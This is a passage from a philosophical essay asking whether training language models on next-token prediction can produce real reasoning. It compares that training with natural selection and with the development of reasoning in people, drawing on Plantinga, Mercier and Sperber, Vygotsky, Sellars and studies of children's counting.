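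This last suggestion goes beyond the counterexample because it gives a reason to expect something like reasoning from this particular objective. Hussain and colleagues offer it only as a possibility and do not claim that language models have cognition. They also exempt critics like Searle, or Bender and Koller, who say what the models are supposed to lack. They object to people who think that calling a model "just a next-token predictor" settles the matter.

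### Levels of selection

Scott Alexander gives a more detailed version in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thinks the phrase "next-token predictor" confuses several levels of description of a language model, and that the same levels apply to humans.

In the human case the outermost level is evolution, which shaped the genome by favoring genes that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. The genome cannot contain a child's native vocabulary or her mother's face, so it supplies ways of learning instead. In the most powerful of these, according to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver next and adjusts its connections when it is wrong. Alexander imagines a teacher who says "three plus three is…". Only a child who has learned to add can reliably predict the next word, so a brain that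 learns by prediction will come to add. He admits that this is oversimplified. When the child later does a sum, she carries the one without thinking about predicting her teacher's next word or about reproducing.

| Level | Human being | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Outer selection | Evolution, for survival and reproduction | Companies, for profit |
| Learning | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
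| What the learning produces | A model of the world, and procedures such as carrying the one | Probably a model of the world, and procedures of some kind |
| Low-level detail | Patterns of activity in neurons | Patterns of activity in the network |

Alexander points out that the popular comparison is slightly off because it pairs evolution in the top row with next-token prediction in the second. The human counterpart of next-token prediction is predicting sensations. He keeps the popular version because more people know that they evolved than have heard that their brains make predictions.

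The flaw doesn't matter if the comparison serves only as a counterexample. The sceptic's principle covers every selection process, so an example from any level will refute it. The flaw matters more if someone argues that language models probably reason because humans do and the two came about in similar ways. Pairing the levels properly strengthens this argument but makes it depend on predictive coding, an influential but not established theory of the brain.

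Alexander also describes a study in which researchers at Anthropic examined how the company's language model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so predicting one is next-token prediction. The researchers found that the network represents the number of characters in the current line as a position on a coiled curve in a six-dimensional space. It compares this number with the expected line length by an operation that amounts to rotating the curve. Nobody designed this method, and the loss formula has no term for counting.

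### What training selects for and what a network computes

In the line-break example, training selected for correct tokens, while the network computes a character count and compares it with a limit. In general, a process selects for the property that decides which variants or adjustments it keeps. We cannot tell from that property alone what the resulting system computes, meaning how it gets from its input to its output.

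Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, apply the distinction to truth. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan had written in 2022 that a bare language model "just models what words are likely to follow from what other words", and had concluded that its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether those words are true. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that telling truth from falsehood may be a good means of predicting words. They compare the model to an investor who cares only about her returns. Decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, represents her as choosing the action a with the highest expected utility:

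EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) U(a, s)

Here s runs over the ways things might turn out, P(s) is the probability she gives to each, and U(a, s) is how much she would value the result of a in that case. Suppose a share will gain £100 if regulators approve a new drug and lose £50 if they don't. If she values only the money, she should buy when she thinks the probability of approval is above one third. Only U represents what she wants, but she will lose money if her probabilities are badly wrong. So she has beliefs even though she is only maximising profit.

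A network that predicts text could be in a similar position. Most people who write out a multiplication get it right, so a network that can compute the product will usually predict the next digits better than one that relies only on how common each digit is. On the process standard, a reasoner needs something like beliefs for its steps to connect, though beliefs alone are not reasoning.

Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question, because some environments put little pressure on a creature to have true beliefs and some even favour creatures that form none. Their own experiments show how hard the question is to answer. They trained probes, small networks that read information off the internal states of a larger one, to tell true statements from false ones as Meta's language model LLaMA 30b processed them. On scientific facts, a subject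 left out of the training, the probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on which layer of the model they read. But when Levinstein and Herrmann negated the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training raised it only to between 53 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently learned to detect some other feature that accompanied truth in the training sentences.

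The probes are also products of selection, and this time the criterion included truth, at least on the training examples. Both sides can therefore appeal to the gap between what a process selects for and what a system computes, since selection for something other than truth may produce a system that tracks truth, and selection for true answers may produce one that doesn't.

### What the counterexample proves

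The human case refutes the claim that a selection process can produce reasoning only if reasoning is part of its criterion. It also refutes the cruder claim that simple objectives always produce simple systems. One counterexample is enough because both claims are universal.

The reply doesn't show that any given objective will produce reasoning. Natural selection also favoured reproduction in oysters, ferns and tapeworms, which do not reason. Someone who knew only that a lineage had undergone selection for reproduction should guess that its members do not reason. A sceptic can therefore claim that language models probably don't reason, rather than that they cannot, and the human example has little force against this weaker claim. To answer it, her opponent would have to explain what made reasoning useful to our ancestors and show that something about predicting text makes it similarly useful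 to a network.

The counterexample also misses the mimicry argument, which does not depend on the claim that simple objectives produce simple systems. Schwitzgebel and Pober argue that a sign loses much of its value as evidence when its resemblance to something else explains why it is there. Natural selection doesn't require such resemblance. Genes for sharper eyesight spread because their bearers had more children, whether or not those children looked like some other sharp-sighted animal. Human evolution shows that reasoning can come from a process whose selection criterion does not include reasoning, but it leaves open whether reasoning can come from selection for the appearance of reasoning. That might be easier, since the appearance of reasoning is at least related to reasoning, or harder, since something that only imitates reasoning can have the same appearance.

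If the viceroy butterfly did begin as a harmless mimic, it evolved its poison in places where resembling the queen butterfly no longer protected it. Predators there would have selected for the poison by reacting to the viceroy's taste, not its wings, so the viceroy is not an example of selection for looking poisonous making a mimic poisonous.

### Plantinga's argument that selection ignores truth

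Both sides accept that selection acts directly on a system's behaviour and only indirectly on the process that produces it. A sceptic can base a second argument on this without mentioning mimicry. If training keeps any process that produces the right outputs, there is no reason to expect that process to be reasoning.

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, makes a very similar argument about human beings. He is arguing against naturalism, which he defines as the belief that there is no God or anything like God, rather than against evolution. Plantinga argues that if naturalism is true and we evolved in the way current theory describes, the probability that our cognitive faculties are reliable, meaning that the great bulk of the beliefs they give us are true, is either low or impossible to estimate. He quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland's claim that a nervous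 system enables an organism to succeed at feeding, fleeing, fighting and reproducing, and that truth "takes the hindmost".

To keep our high opinion of ourselves out of it, he asks us to consider creatures like us on another planet. There are four ways in which their beliefs might be related to their behaviour:

- The beliefs do not cause behaviour at all.
- The beliefs cause behaviour, but what they are about plays no part in this.
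- What the beliefs are about does affect behaviour, but for the worse.
- What the beliefs are about affects behaviour, and for the better.

If beliefs or their contents have no effect on behaviour, natural selection cannot favour true ones. If beliefs affect behaviour in harmful ways, they are unlikely to be true either, and Plantinga thinks this possibility unlikely enough to ignore. The last possibility is the common-sense one, that beliefs affect behaviour in ways that help us survive. He argues that even then false beliefs can produce the same behaviour as true ones, because behaviour also depends on desires. He imagines a prehistoric man called Paul who meets a hungry tiger. Paul might think the tiger is a friendly pussycat, want to pet it, and run away because he believes that is the best way to pet it. Or he might take the tiger for the starting signal of a race. Paul could even be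 wrong about nearly everything and still behave sensibly. If he thought every plant and animal was a witch, he could still avoid the tiger-witches and eat the berry-witches.

Plantinga combines the possibilities in a weighted average. Let C be the claim that the contents of beliefs affect behaviour. Then

P(R | N & E) = P(R | N & E & C) P(C | N & E) + P(R | N & E & not-C) P(not-C | N & E)

He calls it laughable to assign exact numbers here, but offers some to make the argument concrete. If C is true, he puts the probability that our faculties are reliable at 0.9, as a concession to his opponents. If C is false, he puts it at 0.2. He gives C itself a probability of 0.3, so the overall probability of reliable faculties is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.41. He argues that a naturalist who accepts this estimate has a reason to doubt her own faculties, and therefore everything they have led her to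 believe, including naturalism and evolution.

The much-discussed example of Paul has little to do with the low figure, since Plantinga concedes 0.9 in the case it illustrates. The figure comes from the 0.3 he assigns to C. If C had a probability of 0.9 and everything else stayed the same, the result would be 0.83. Plantinga gives C a low probability because, if a belief is a structure in the brain, its physical properties seem to move the muscles whatever the belief is about. One can say the same of a neural network, whose output follows from its numbers whatever they represent. A naturalist might answer that a brain state is about tigers partly because it regularly occurs when tigers are present, and that if it had occurred with trees instead, the animal would have run from trees and not from tigers. On this view content affects behaviour, and the answer would work as well for a network.

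Plantinga considers a related objection, that the content of a belief is just a set of physical properties. He replies that the properties would be just as useful if the content were false, so each belief has about an even chance of being true. He calculates that for 1,000 independent beliefs, the probability that at least three quarters are true is below 10⁻⁵⁸. But a creature's beliefs are not independent, because it forms thousands of them with the same pair of eyes, and if the eyes work well, most of those beliefs will be true.

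### Does selection favour true beliefs?

Other philosophers have expected evolution to favour truth. In the best-known statement of this view, which Levinstein and Herrmann quote, W. V. Quine wrote in 1969 that creatures that persistently draw the wrong general conclusions from experience "have a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". Quine was thinking of our sense of which things are similar. An animal that has been stung by one wasp has to treat other wasps, but not everything else it meets, as the same sort of thing. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he says that so far as this sense fits the regularities of nature, it is presumably a product of natural selection. He adds that it changes as a person matures, and that science eventually replaces it with standards further removed from immediate experience, so he credited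 selection with only a workable start to human reasoning.

Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, builds a more ambitious argument from hints by Daniel Dennett. True beliefs generally help an organism cope with its environment, so natural selection will favour ways of drawing conclusions that usually lead to true beliefs. These ways are rational, so natural selection favours rationality, and psychologists who report widespread irrationality in humans must have misread their results.

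Stich denies that selection favours whatever usually leads to truth. His counterexample comes from experiments in which the psychologist John Garcia and his co-workers gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode the rats avoided the flavour. Other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage they had eaten in, or food pellets of an unusual size. They behaved as though they believed that anything with that flavour would make them ill, which was false in the laboratory. Stich suspects that food doesn't cause most illnesses in wild rats either, though he knows of no studies. If he is right, natural selection gave rats a rule that misleads them more often than not.

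To see how this could happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance that the food was to blame is one in five, that missing a harmless food does a rat 1 unit of harm, and that eating a poisonous one does 50. Avoiding the food then does 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units of harm on average, and eating it does 0.2 × 50 = 10. The rat is much better off avoiding the food, even though the belief that it is poisonous would be false four times out of five.

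But a rat that correctly put the risk at one in five would avoid the food too, so selection on behaviour cannot distinguish it from the mistaken rat unless conditions change. In a famine, missing a harmless food might do 20 units of harm, so that avoiding the food does 16 on average and eating it still does 10. The accurate rat now eats, and the mistaken one goes hungry. C. L. Stephens, who had published a paper on the evolution of true belief in 2001, remarked in a comment on Evolving Thoughts' *The evolution of common sense on Scientific American* that such "better safe than sorry" arguments have limited scope. The famine suggests one limit, which is that a false belief that suits one decision is likely to cause trouble when it has to guide many others.

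Human reasoning also has systematic faults. Stich reports an experiment in which the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four half-covered cards and asked which ones they must uncover to find out whether every card with a circle on the left has a circle on the right. Only 5 of 128 university students answered correctly. The common mistake was not uncovering a card that could have disproved the rule. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 out of 24 people got it right, though the logic is the same. Performance depended on the subject matter, which is also a common complaint about language models, but most of us would still say that the 22 people reasoned.

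Richard Feldman (1988), in *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection*, argues that some of Stich's criticisms in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* rest on unsubstantiated interpretations of the psychological experiments, but he raises other objections to the inference from survival to rationality. Roche and Sober show that organisms that take risks in forming beliefs can be fitter than organisms that take none, so we should expect some false beliefs. Selection therefore does not guarantee true beliefs, but it might still make them more likely.

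### Fitelson and Sober's criticism

Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, argue that Plantinga overlooks which traits were available for selection to act on. Zebras evolved to run from lions rather than fire machine guns at them because no zebra ever had a machine gun, not because running was more useful. Similarly, Paul's belief about petting tigers would have had to occur in some actual population before selection could favour it, and Plantinga shows only that such beliefs are conceivable.

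The sceptic about language models is in a stronger position here than Plantinga. She doesn't have to imagine her shortcuts, because researchers keep finding them, as with the probes that failed on negated sentences. The comparison with evolution cannot show whether a network could also learn to reason, or how easily gradient descent would find a way to do it.

A second criticism, in one of their notes, concerns the claim that selection ignores truth. All this claim means, according to Fitelson and Sober, is that once we know how useful the behaviour is that a set of beliefs produces, learning whether the beliefs are true tells us nothing more about whether they will evolve:

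P(B evolves | B is adaptive & B is true) = P(B evolves | B is adaptive & B is false)

Plantinga takes this to mean that true beliefs are no more likely to evolve than false ones:

P(B evolves | B is true) = P(B evolves | B is false)

The second equation does not follow from the first. Fitelson and Sober use the analogy of a barometer. A low reading doesn't make rain any more probable if we already know that a storm is approaching, but it does if we don't know, because low readings usually go with storms.

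The same applies to training. Suppose that training keeps a process with probability 0.8 if it gives good outputs and 0.1 if it doesn't, and that nothing else about the process matters. Suppose also that a reasoning process gives good outputs with probability 0.9 and a shortcut with probability 0.3. Training then keeps the reasoning process with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73 and the shortcut with probability 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.31. Training favours reasoning here even though it responds only to outputs. If the shortcut also gave good outputs with probability 0.9, the advantage would disappear.

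So a sceptic who argues that training checks only outputs must also claim that shortcuts do about as well as reasoning on those outputs, or that networks find shortcuts much more easily. Either claim may be true, but she needs evidence for it.

Fitelson and Sober also object to treating reliability as a single thing. They say it would not be surprising, from an evolutionary point of view, if humans were very good at forming beliefs about practical matters that affect survival and less good at philosophy or theoretical science. Plantinga himself remarks that only the occasional assistant professor of logic needs Gödel's theorems to survive and reproduce, yet people did prove them. Fitelson and Sober suggest that such abilities can carry over from practical matters, since modus ponens may be useful both for avoiding tigers and for doing quantum physics. They present this as a possibility, because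 a device that is reliable where it evolved may be unreliable elsewhere.

### The same standard for people and machines

Suppose a sceptic claims that selection on behaviour alone cannot produce real reasoning. Natural selection acted on our ancestors only through what they did and how their bodies worked. If nothing else shaped our minds, her claim implies that humans do not really reason, and so that she did not reach it by reasoning. To avoid this result, she has to give up either the claim or one of these assumptions about how our minds were shaped.

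She could follow Plantinga, who thinks our faculties are reliable and rejects naturalism. If God guided evolution so that we could reason, then unguided selection did not produce us, and humans are not a counterexample. This position is consistent, but few sceptics about language models would be happy to rely on it.

She might say instead that people learn to reason during their lives, from experience and from teachers. They do, but this learning also works by correcting outputs. A teacher who corrects a proof sees only what the student wrote, and a child who misjudges a jump falls regardless of what went on in her head. If selection on outputs can never favour a particular inner process, it is hard to see how this kind of correction could.

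A more moderate sceptic says only that selection on behaviour is unlikely to produce reasoning, and she can still accept that people reason. Fitelson and Sober point out that if you draw the seven of diamonds, you don't conclude that the deck was rigged just because the chance was 1 in 52. We also have plenty of other evidence that people reason. A low prior probability can't settle whether language models reason either, because other evidence could outweigh it. But our evidence about people doesn't carry over to models. We shouldn't infer that a model reasons just because gradient descent made it, as we don't infer that people reason just because natural selection made them.

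Finally, she can limit her claim to selection for resemblance. Training on human text rewards a network for matching what creatures that already reason have written, which gives it an opportunity to fake reasoning. The first reasoners among our ancestors had no reasoners to copy. This is her best option, because the comparison with human evolution, as presented so far, doesn't address it. It would if our ancestors' reasoning developed partly because their arguments impressed other people.

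## How humans came to reason by persuading and copying one another

In *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber (2011) propose that people evolved the ability to give reasons mainly to convince others, and the ability to weigh reasons mainly to avoid being misled. If they are right, human evolution selected partly for the appearance of good reasoning, since an argument would have benefited a speaker only if it seemed good to her listener.

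### The argumentative theory

Mercier and Sperber distinguish reasoning from inference. They define an inference as any process whose output follows, at least probably, from its input, and perception is full of inferences that nobody notices. Someone reasons only when she is aware of premises as reasons to accept a conclusion, which is close to Boghossian's taking condition. They say there is no evidence that other animals or children too young to talk do this. They also think every argument, however long, rests on intuitions that one thing follows from another. These intuitions come from a mental mechanism whose workings we cannot observe in ourselves.

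Their evolutionary story starts with the risk of deception in communication. Listeners gain a great deal from what others tell them, but speakers can also gain by deceiving them, and if that happened too often, people would stop listening. A stag's antlers prove that he is strong enough to grow them, but people can rarely prove a claim just by making it. So listeners judge a message by how far they trust the speaker and whether it fits what they already believe. A surprising claim from a stranger fails both tests, even if it is true.

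An argument can get such a claim accepted. Suppose a woman tells a companion that the herd has crossed the river. He doesn't trust her judgement, but he can see that fresh tracks lead down to the water and that none lead away from it along the bank. If she points out that the herd must then have crossed, he can check the inference himself without trusting her.

The theory predicts that people hold their own arguments to a lower standard than other people's. A speaker would look for reasons that support her view and neglect reasons against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias or myside bias. She could also start with a fairly weak argument, because she can improve it after hearing her listener's objections. As a result, Mercier and Sperber told Prosocial World (2018), people are biased and lazy when they produce reasons, so they seldom correct their own mistaken intuitions. Listeners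 would be more careful, especially when they disagree. The theory therefore predicts that people reason worst alone and best in discussion with someone who disagrees with them.

Some older experiments fit these predictions. In 1979 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo gave students arguments for a compulsory final exam. Some heard a strong argument, that graduate schools preferred applicants who had passed one. Others heard a weak argument, a graduate student's complaint that undergraduates should have to take such exams because he and his fellow students did. Students whom the exam would affect responded much more to the strong argument than to the weak one. In other studies, people who had to defend their own views rarely thought of objections to them, but nearly all the mock jurors in one group could find objections to a verdict they had not chosen.

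### The selection task, alone and in groups

The best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task, the card puzzle that becomes easy when it is about stamped envelopes. In a common version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the back.

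Only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, so the cards to turn over are the E and the 7. Many people choose the E and the 4, but nothing behind the 4 could break the rule.

Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave the task to 143 undergraduates. Some worked alone, and others discussed it in groups of five or six. Nine per cent of the individuals chose the right cards, compared with 75 per cent of the groups.

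A group has an advantage even without discussion, since it is more likely to contain somebody who can solve the problem. If each student has a 9 per cent chance, the probability that at least one member of a group of n can solve it is

1 − 0.91ⁿ

The chance that a group includes at least one student who would solve the problem alone is about 0.38 for groups of five and 0.43 for groups of six. So even if every such student convinced the rest of the group, only about 40 per cent of the groups should have succeeded. The other successes must have come from groups in which nobody would have found the answer alone. Mercier and Sperber report that in many such experiments no member has the whole answer at the start, and the group keeps the correct parts of several wrong answers. Transcripts also show that most people change their minds only once they see why their first answer was wrong, rather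 than simply deferring to a clever member.

But discussion may not be the only thing that helps. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, Boris Maciejovsky and David Budescu replaced it with competitive auctions, in which participants had conflicting interests. They learned as much about the selection task as others did from ordinary group work. Maciejovsky and Budescu attribute this to feedback from the payoffs and to the pooling of information. So people can learn to solve the task without persuading each other, provided that they learn what others answered and how well their own answers are doing.

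Groups can also make reasoning worse. When everyone already agrees, each member adds reasons for the shared view that nobody examines, and the group ends up more confident than it began. Moshman later concluded that small groups are sometimes more rational than any of their members and sometimes less, depending partly on whether members respect reasons and one another.

### Rejecting one's own arguments

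If people are lazy about their own arguments but careful about other people's, they should sometimes reject their own argument when they think it is someone else's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this with a trick. They gave 237 people in the United States five short logic problems online, and asked them to choose one of five answers to each and explain their choice. The participants then saw each problem again, with their earlier answer and an answer and explanation supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds.

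Trouche and colleagues swapped the answers on one problem. Participants who had answered wrongly read that they had given the right answer, and that someone else had given their wrong answer and the explanation they had written for it. Participants who had answered correctly read that they had given a common wrong answer. When the researchers later described the swap, 53 per cent said they had noticed it. Of the remaining 108 people in the analysis, 60 rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier.

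They were selective, rejecting 66 per cent of their own arguments for invalid answers but only 41 per cent of those for valid ones. A second experiment asked 174 people for a quick intuitive answer and then for a justification. Writing the justification made little difference, since most people kept their first answer and were about as likely to keep a wrong one as a right one. When the same arguments were presented as someone else's, people who missed the swap rejected 69 per cent of those for invalid answers and 43 per cent of those for valid ones.

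The analysis leaves out people who noticed the trick, and Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that they tended to have done well on the problems. Perhaps the others were just not paying much attention. Inattention alone would not explain why they were better at telling good arguments from bad the second time, but it does mean the figures may not hold for careful reasoners.

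After the swap, a participant who had answered wrongly also saw the right answer, labelled as her own. She may have kept it because comparing it with her original answer made her mistake obvious. The experiment shows that people can find faults in arguments they were content to write. It is less clear how much of this comes from thinking the argument is someone else's and how much from seeing a better answer next to it.

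### Other accounts of what reasoning is for

Mercier and Sperber's main opponents, whom they call intellectualists, think reasoning evolved to give each person better beliefs and decisions. Intellectualists have to explain why people so often use it to defend what they already believe. Wald and Smith, in *Collectivized Intellectualism*, answer that reasoning does serve individual judgement, but evolved to do so in groups. They compare it to pack hunting, in which each wolf hunts to feed itself and its young but can take larger prey with others than alone. If each person explores the case for her own view in depth, the group examines more views without duplicating effort, and others can catch an early mistake before she builds a long chain of reasoning on it.

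This account predicts nearly the same experimental results as Mercier and Sperber's, so the selection task can't be used to choose between them. Wald and Smith instead argue that early humans would seldom have needed arguments for the purpose Mercier and Sperber describe, but would have had many chances to benefit from thinking together. Mercier and Sperber concede that there can hardly be archaeological evidence about this, though anthropologists have often seen people argue in small traditional societies.

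The philosopher Andy Norman proposes that reasoning evolved to align people's intentions. According to Stimmel (2016), in *Picking Sides*, Norman thinks that giving reasons helped our ancestors both to build the shared outlook they needed for activities such as hunting together and to understand the world. The need for agreement does not by itself explain why people came to recognise good arguments, since a group can also agree on a plan because of a bad argument that everyone finds convincing. The need to understand the world helps explain it, because a group that agrees to hunt where there are no animals will go hungry.

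Several commentaries published with Mercier and Sperber's article accept that reasoning may have begun as argument but dispute its later role. The psychologist Jonathan Evans thinks evolution then put the ability to a new use, thinking about the future. Governments have refrained from using nuclear weapons since 1945, presumably because they could foresee the consequences, and learning from past successes would not have been enough for that. Jean-Louis Dessalles, by contrast, thinks people argue to show off how good they are at spotting errors, and that better knowledge is a side effect.

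Mercier and Sperber (2019) observe that if people are good at evaluating arguments, as their theory holds, scientific discussion should gradually eliminate the wrong theories and leave some version of theirs. They suggest that this has not happened yet partly because people underestimate how well exchanging arguments works.

Of these accounts, Dessalles's comes closest to selection for appearances, but even in his account people display a real skill. On Mercier and Sperber's account, only speakers benefit from looking right. Listeners benefit from accepting true claims and rejecting false ones, so selection favoured good evaluation whether or not it impressed anyone. How far this prevents faking depends on how well listeners can check an argument. Human evolution may therefore have rewarded persuasion without rewarding only the appearance of reasoning. The biases in speakers' arguments suggest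 that selection for persuasion still affected how people reason.

The theory also assumes that the earliest arguers could already draw conclusions from what they saw. They then acquired the ability to represent how what they saw supported those conclusions, and to present that support to others. If so, arguing turned creatures that could already make inferences into reasoners, and we cannot tell from the theory what the same pressure would do to something that could not make them.

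### Speech turned inward

Even if people evolved to argue with each other, each child still has to learn to reason alone. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that such abilities appear twice, first between people and then within the child. In *Thinking and Speech* (1934), he developed this idea by studying young children who talk aloud to nobody in particular while they play. He thought this speech went inward and became verbal thought. Jean Piaget had taken it as a sign that the children could not yet adapt their speech to a listener, and expected it to fade as they became more social.

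To test this, he and his colleagues made the children's activities harder. For example, a child might sit down to draw and find the right pencil missing. The amount of self-directed talk nearly doubled, and some of it was planning. One child looked for a blue pencil, couldn't find one, and told himself that he could use the red one and wet it to make it darker. When the children were among others who were deaf or spoke a different language, they talked to themselves much less. This suggests that the talk had grown out of conversation and had not yet fully separated from it. Vygotsky described the experiments only briefly, so it is hard to judge how strong the effects were.

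He thought argument developed the same way. Children try to prove their points to each other before they privately check the grounds for their own opinions. The philosopher Keith Frankish makes a similar proposal in his commentary on Mercier and Sperber. To build an argument, a person needs some grasp of rules like modus ponens. Frankish thinks people, especially in early societies, would have known these as rules about words rather than as abstract logical principles, because anyone can learn rules about words by arguing with peers. Private reasoning would then be public argument conducted in inner speech. It might even keep the adversarial form, since people often have to defend their decisions against their own later doubts.

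This would be a clear case of outward form turning into a way of thinking. But reasoning cannot consist entirely in inner speech. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and her colleagues reported on three patients with brain damage who could no longer tell sentences like "the man chased the lion" and "the lion chased the man" apart. They could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets, where the order of the steps matters as word order does in a sentence. Their cases show that a skill people learn through language need not keep depending on it. But the patients had learned arithmetic before they lost their grammar, so their cases are not evidence against the claim that people need language to acquire such skills.

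### Syllogisms and schooling

Vygotsky's colleague Alexander Luria studied the effects of culture on reasoning in Central Asia in the early 1930s, when Soviet schools and collective farms were just reaching remote villages. He told people that all bears are white in the far north, where there is snow, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north and always has snow. Then he asked what colour the bears were there. A man who could not read answered that he had seen only a black bear and did not talk about what he had not seen. People with even a little schooling usually drew the conclusion.

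Sylvia Scribner, who worked with Michael Cole in Liberia in the 1970s, argued that the villagers could reason logically. One Kpelle farmer was told that all Kpelle men are rice farmers and that Mr Smith is not a rice farmer. Asked whether Mr Smith was a Kpelle man, he replied that he could not answer because he had never met him. He was reasoning from a premise of his own, that he could judge only people he knew. Scribner found that unschooled people usually reached the right conclusion when they accepted the premises they were given. She suggested that people learn in school a kind of conversation in which they answer using only the information in the question.

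In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole separated the effects of schooling from those of literacy by studying the Vai people of Liberia, who learn their own script from friends and relatives rather than at school. Vai people who could read only that script did no better on syllogisms than those who could not read. Those who had attended an English-language school did better, most clearly in how they explained their answers.

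Later research supports Scribner's interpretation. Dias, Roazzi and Harris (2005), in *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, found that Brazilian adults with little or no schooling reasoned from strange premises more readily when the premises were described as being about another planet. They must already have had the logical ability, since a few words of introduction could hardly have given it to them. The introduction made it clear that they should use it on premises they had no reason to believe.

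So a pupil who learns to talk in syllogisms learns an outward form, but she already has much of the competence behind it. School still adds something valuable, because someone who can reason from premises she doesn't believe can work out what would follow if they were true. The studies are therefore better evidence of how people extend a capacity to new material than of where the capacity comes from.

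### From trained patterns to rules

The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars tried to explain the earlier step, from trained speech to reasoning. In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), he asks how a child could learn the rules of her language. If following a rule means understanding a statement of it and acting accordingly, she must already have a language to understand the statement, and must follow that language's rules too. This problem resembles the Tortoise's regress. But if she merely happens to speak as the rules require, she isn't following them.

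Sellars's solution is pattern-governed behaviour, which occurs because it belongs to a pattern, although the creature doesn't intend to produce that pattern. In his example, a honeybee makes each turn of its dance because dances of that shape led earlier bees to nectar and so helped them survive, but no bee has to have the shape in mind. Children acquire patterns through training instead. Adults encourage what fits the rules and correct what doesn't, until the child says "red" when she sees something red, goes from "it's red" to "it's coloured", and leaves after saying "I'm going now".

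In later work he distinguished what ought to be the case from what somebody ought to do. A clock ought to strike on the hour, but only its owner can fix it if it doesn't. Similarly, a small child ought to go from calling something "red" to calling it "coloured", but at first only her parents can make sure she does. She follows the rule herself once she has enough language to recognise and correct mistakes in her own speech and other people's, and by then she can also train someone else.

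On Sellars's account, a child first says "so" because she has been trained to, and the word becomes part of reasoning when she takes over the job of correcting her use of it. This is close to Broome's requirement that a reasoner be open to correction. The account explains how a child could go from producing the outward form of reasoning to reasoning competently, but Sellars does not show that more training of the same kind is enough to get her there. She may need some further ability before she can correct herself. The account also requires trainers who already know the rules. Frankish suggests that the rules of argument might have built up gradually over generations, in which case no first trainer would have had to know them all.

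In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people inherit some of their mental mechanisms from their culture, not just their beliefs and skills. Her clearest example is reading. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have built a reading system into the genes, yet literate people have brain areas that specialise in written words. Heyes thinks that imitation, language and the understanding of other minds arise in a similar way. A baby cannot see her own face, for example, so she may learn to copy expressions by looking in mirrors and watching adults copy hers. Genes contribute a powerful general ability to learn and an early interest in faces and voices.

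Reasoning is not one of Heyes's main cases, and many psychologists think that language and the understanding of minds depend on more specialised inheritance than she allows. But the example of reading is hard to dispute. A teacher cannot pass on the connections in her brain. The pupil only sees marks and hears sounds and corrections, and the pupil's brain develops a process that makes sense of them. So outward behaviour can be enough to transmit a new inner process, at least between creatures whose brains are already much alike.

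### Are children mimics?

Schwitzgebel and Pober deny that children's language learning is mainly mimicry, although it involves a lot of imitation. They point to the child who repeats a new word for an object, such as "blicket", and the child whose "no" expresses real reluctance. They do count some childhood speech as mimicry, as when a child grabs a pretend briefcase and announces that she will be late for work.

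Counting is a harder case for them. Many two- and three-year-olds can recite the numbers to five or beyond while pointing at a row of toys. In the early 1990s the psychologist Karen Wynn asked such children to give her a particular number of toys. Many who could count past three grabbed a handful when she asked for three. Children typically learn what "one" means, then "two" some months later, then "three", and only then realise that the last number in a count is how many things there are.

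For a while, then, the child appears to know how many toys there are but doesn't. If she recites the numbers because adults are delighted to hear her count, and not just because she likes the rhythm, her reciting fits Schwitzgebel and Pober's definition of mimicry. This shows that a performance can begin as mimicry and become the real thing in the same child, though it doesn't refute their claim, which is about the main way children learn language. Reciting the list probably isn't enough by itself, since she also handles toys, hears people talk about two shoes, and finds out that she has handed over the wrong number.

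Their contrast is also weaker for the words of reasoning than for "blicket", because nobody can point at what "so" or "unless" refers to. A child has to learn these words largely from how people use them and what they accept or challenge, so she may well say "because" before she can tell a good reason from a bad one. If she gives her father a poor reason for staying up late, he can ask what it has to do with staying up, and she then has to find a better reason to persuade him.

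People can therefore learn the outward form of a skill before they have the skill itself, and the form can help them acquire it. In the cases we know best, however, the learner could already draw some conclusions, and she was corrected by something other than how her performance looked, either a handful of toys or a listener who understood the argument. Nobody has observed a person go from the form to the skill without such help. Psychologists still disagree about how much of the starting capacity is genetic, and about whether our ancestors first reasoned to persuade each other or to find things out together.

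## When reproducing the look of reasoning requires reasoning

Some children can recite the numbers but cannot yet hand over three toys when asked. If nobody ever asked them for toys, they could go on reciting without learning to count. In general, a copier needs the underlying capacity only if it has no easier way to produce the right performances. So to find out whether copying written reasoning requires reasoning, we have to compare how hard it is to reason, to memorise and to fake.

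### A machine that only looks things up

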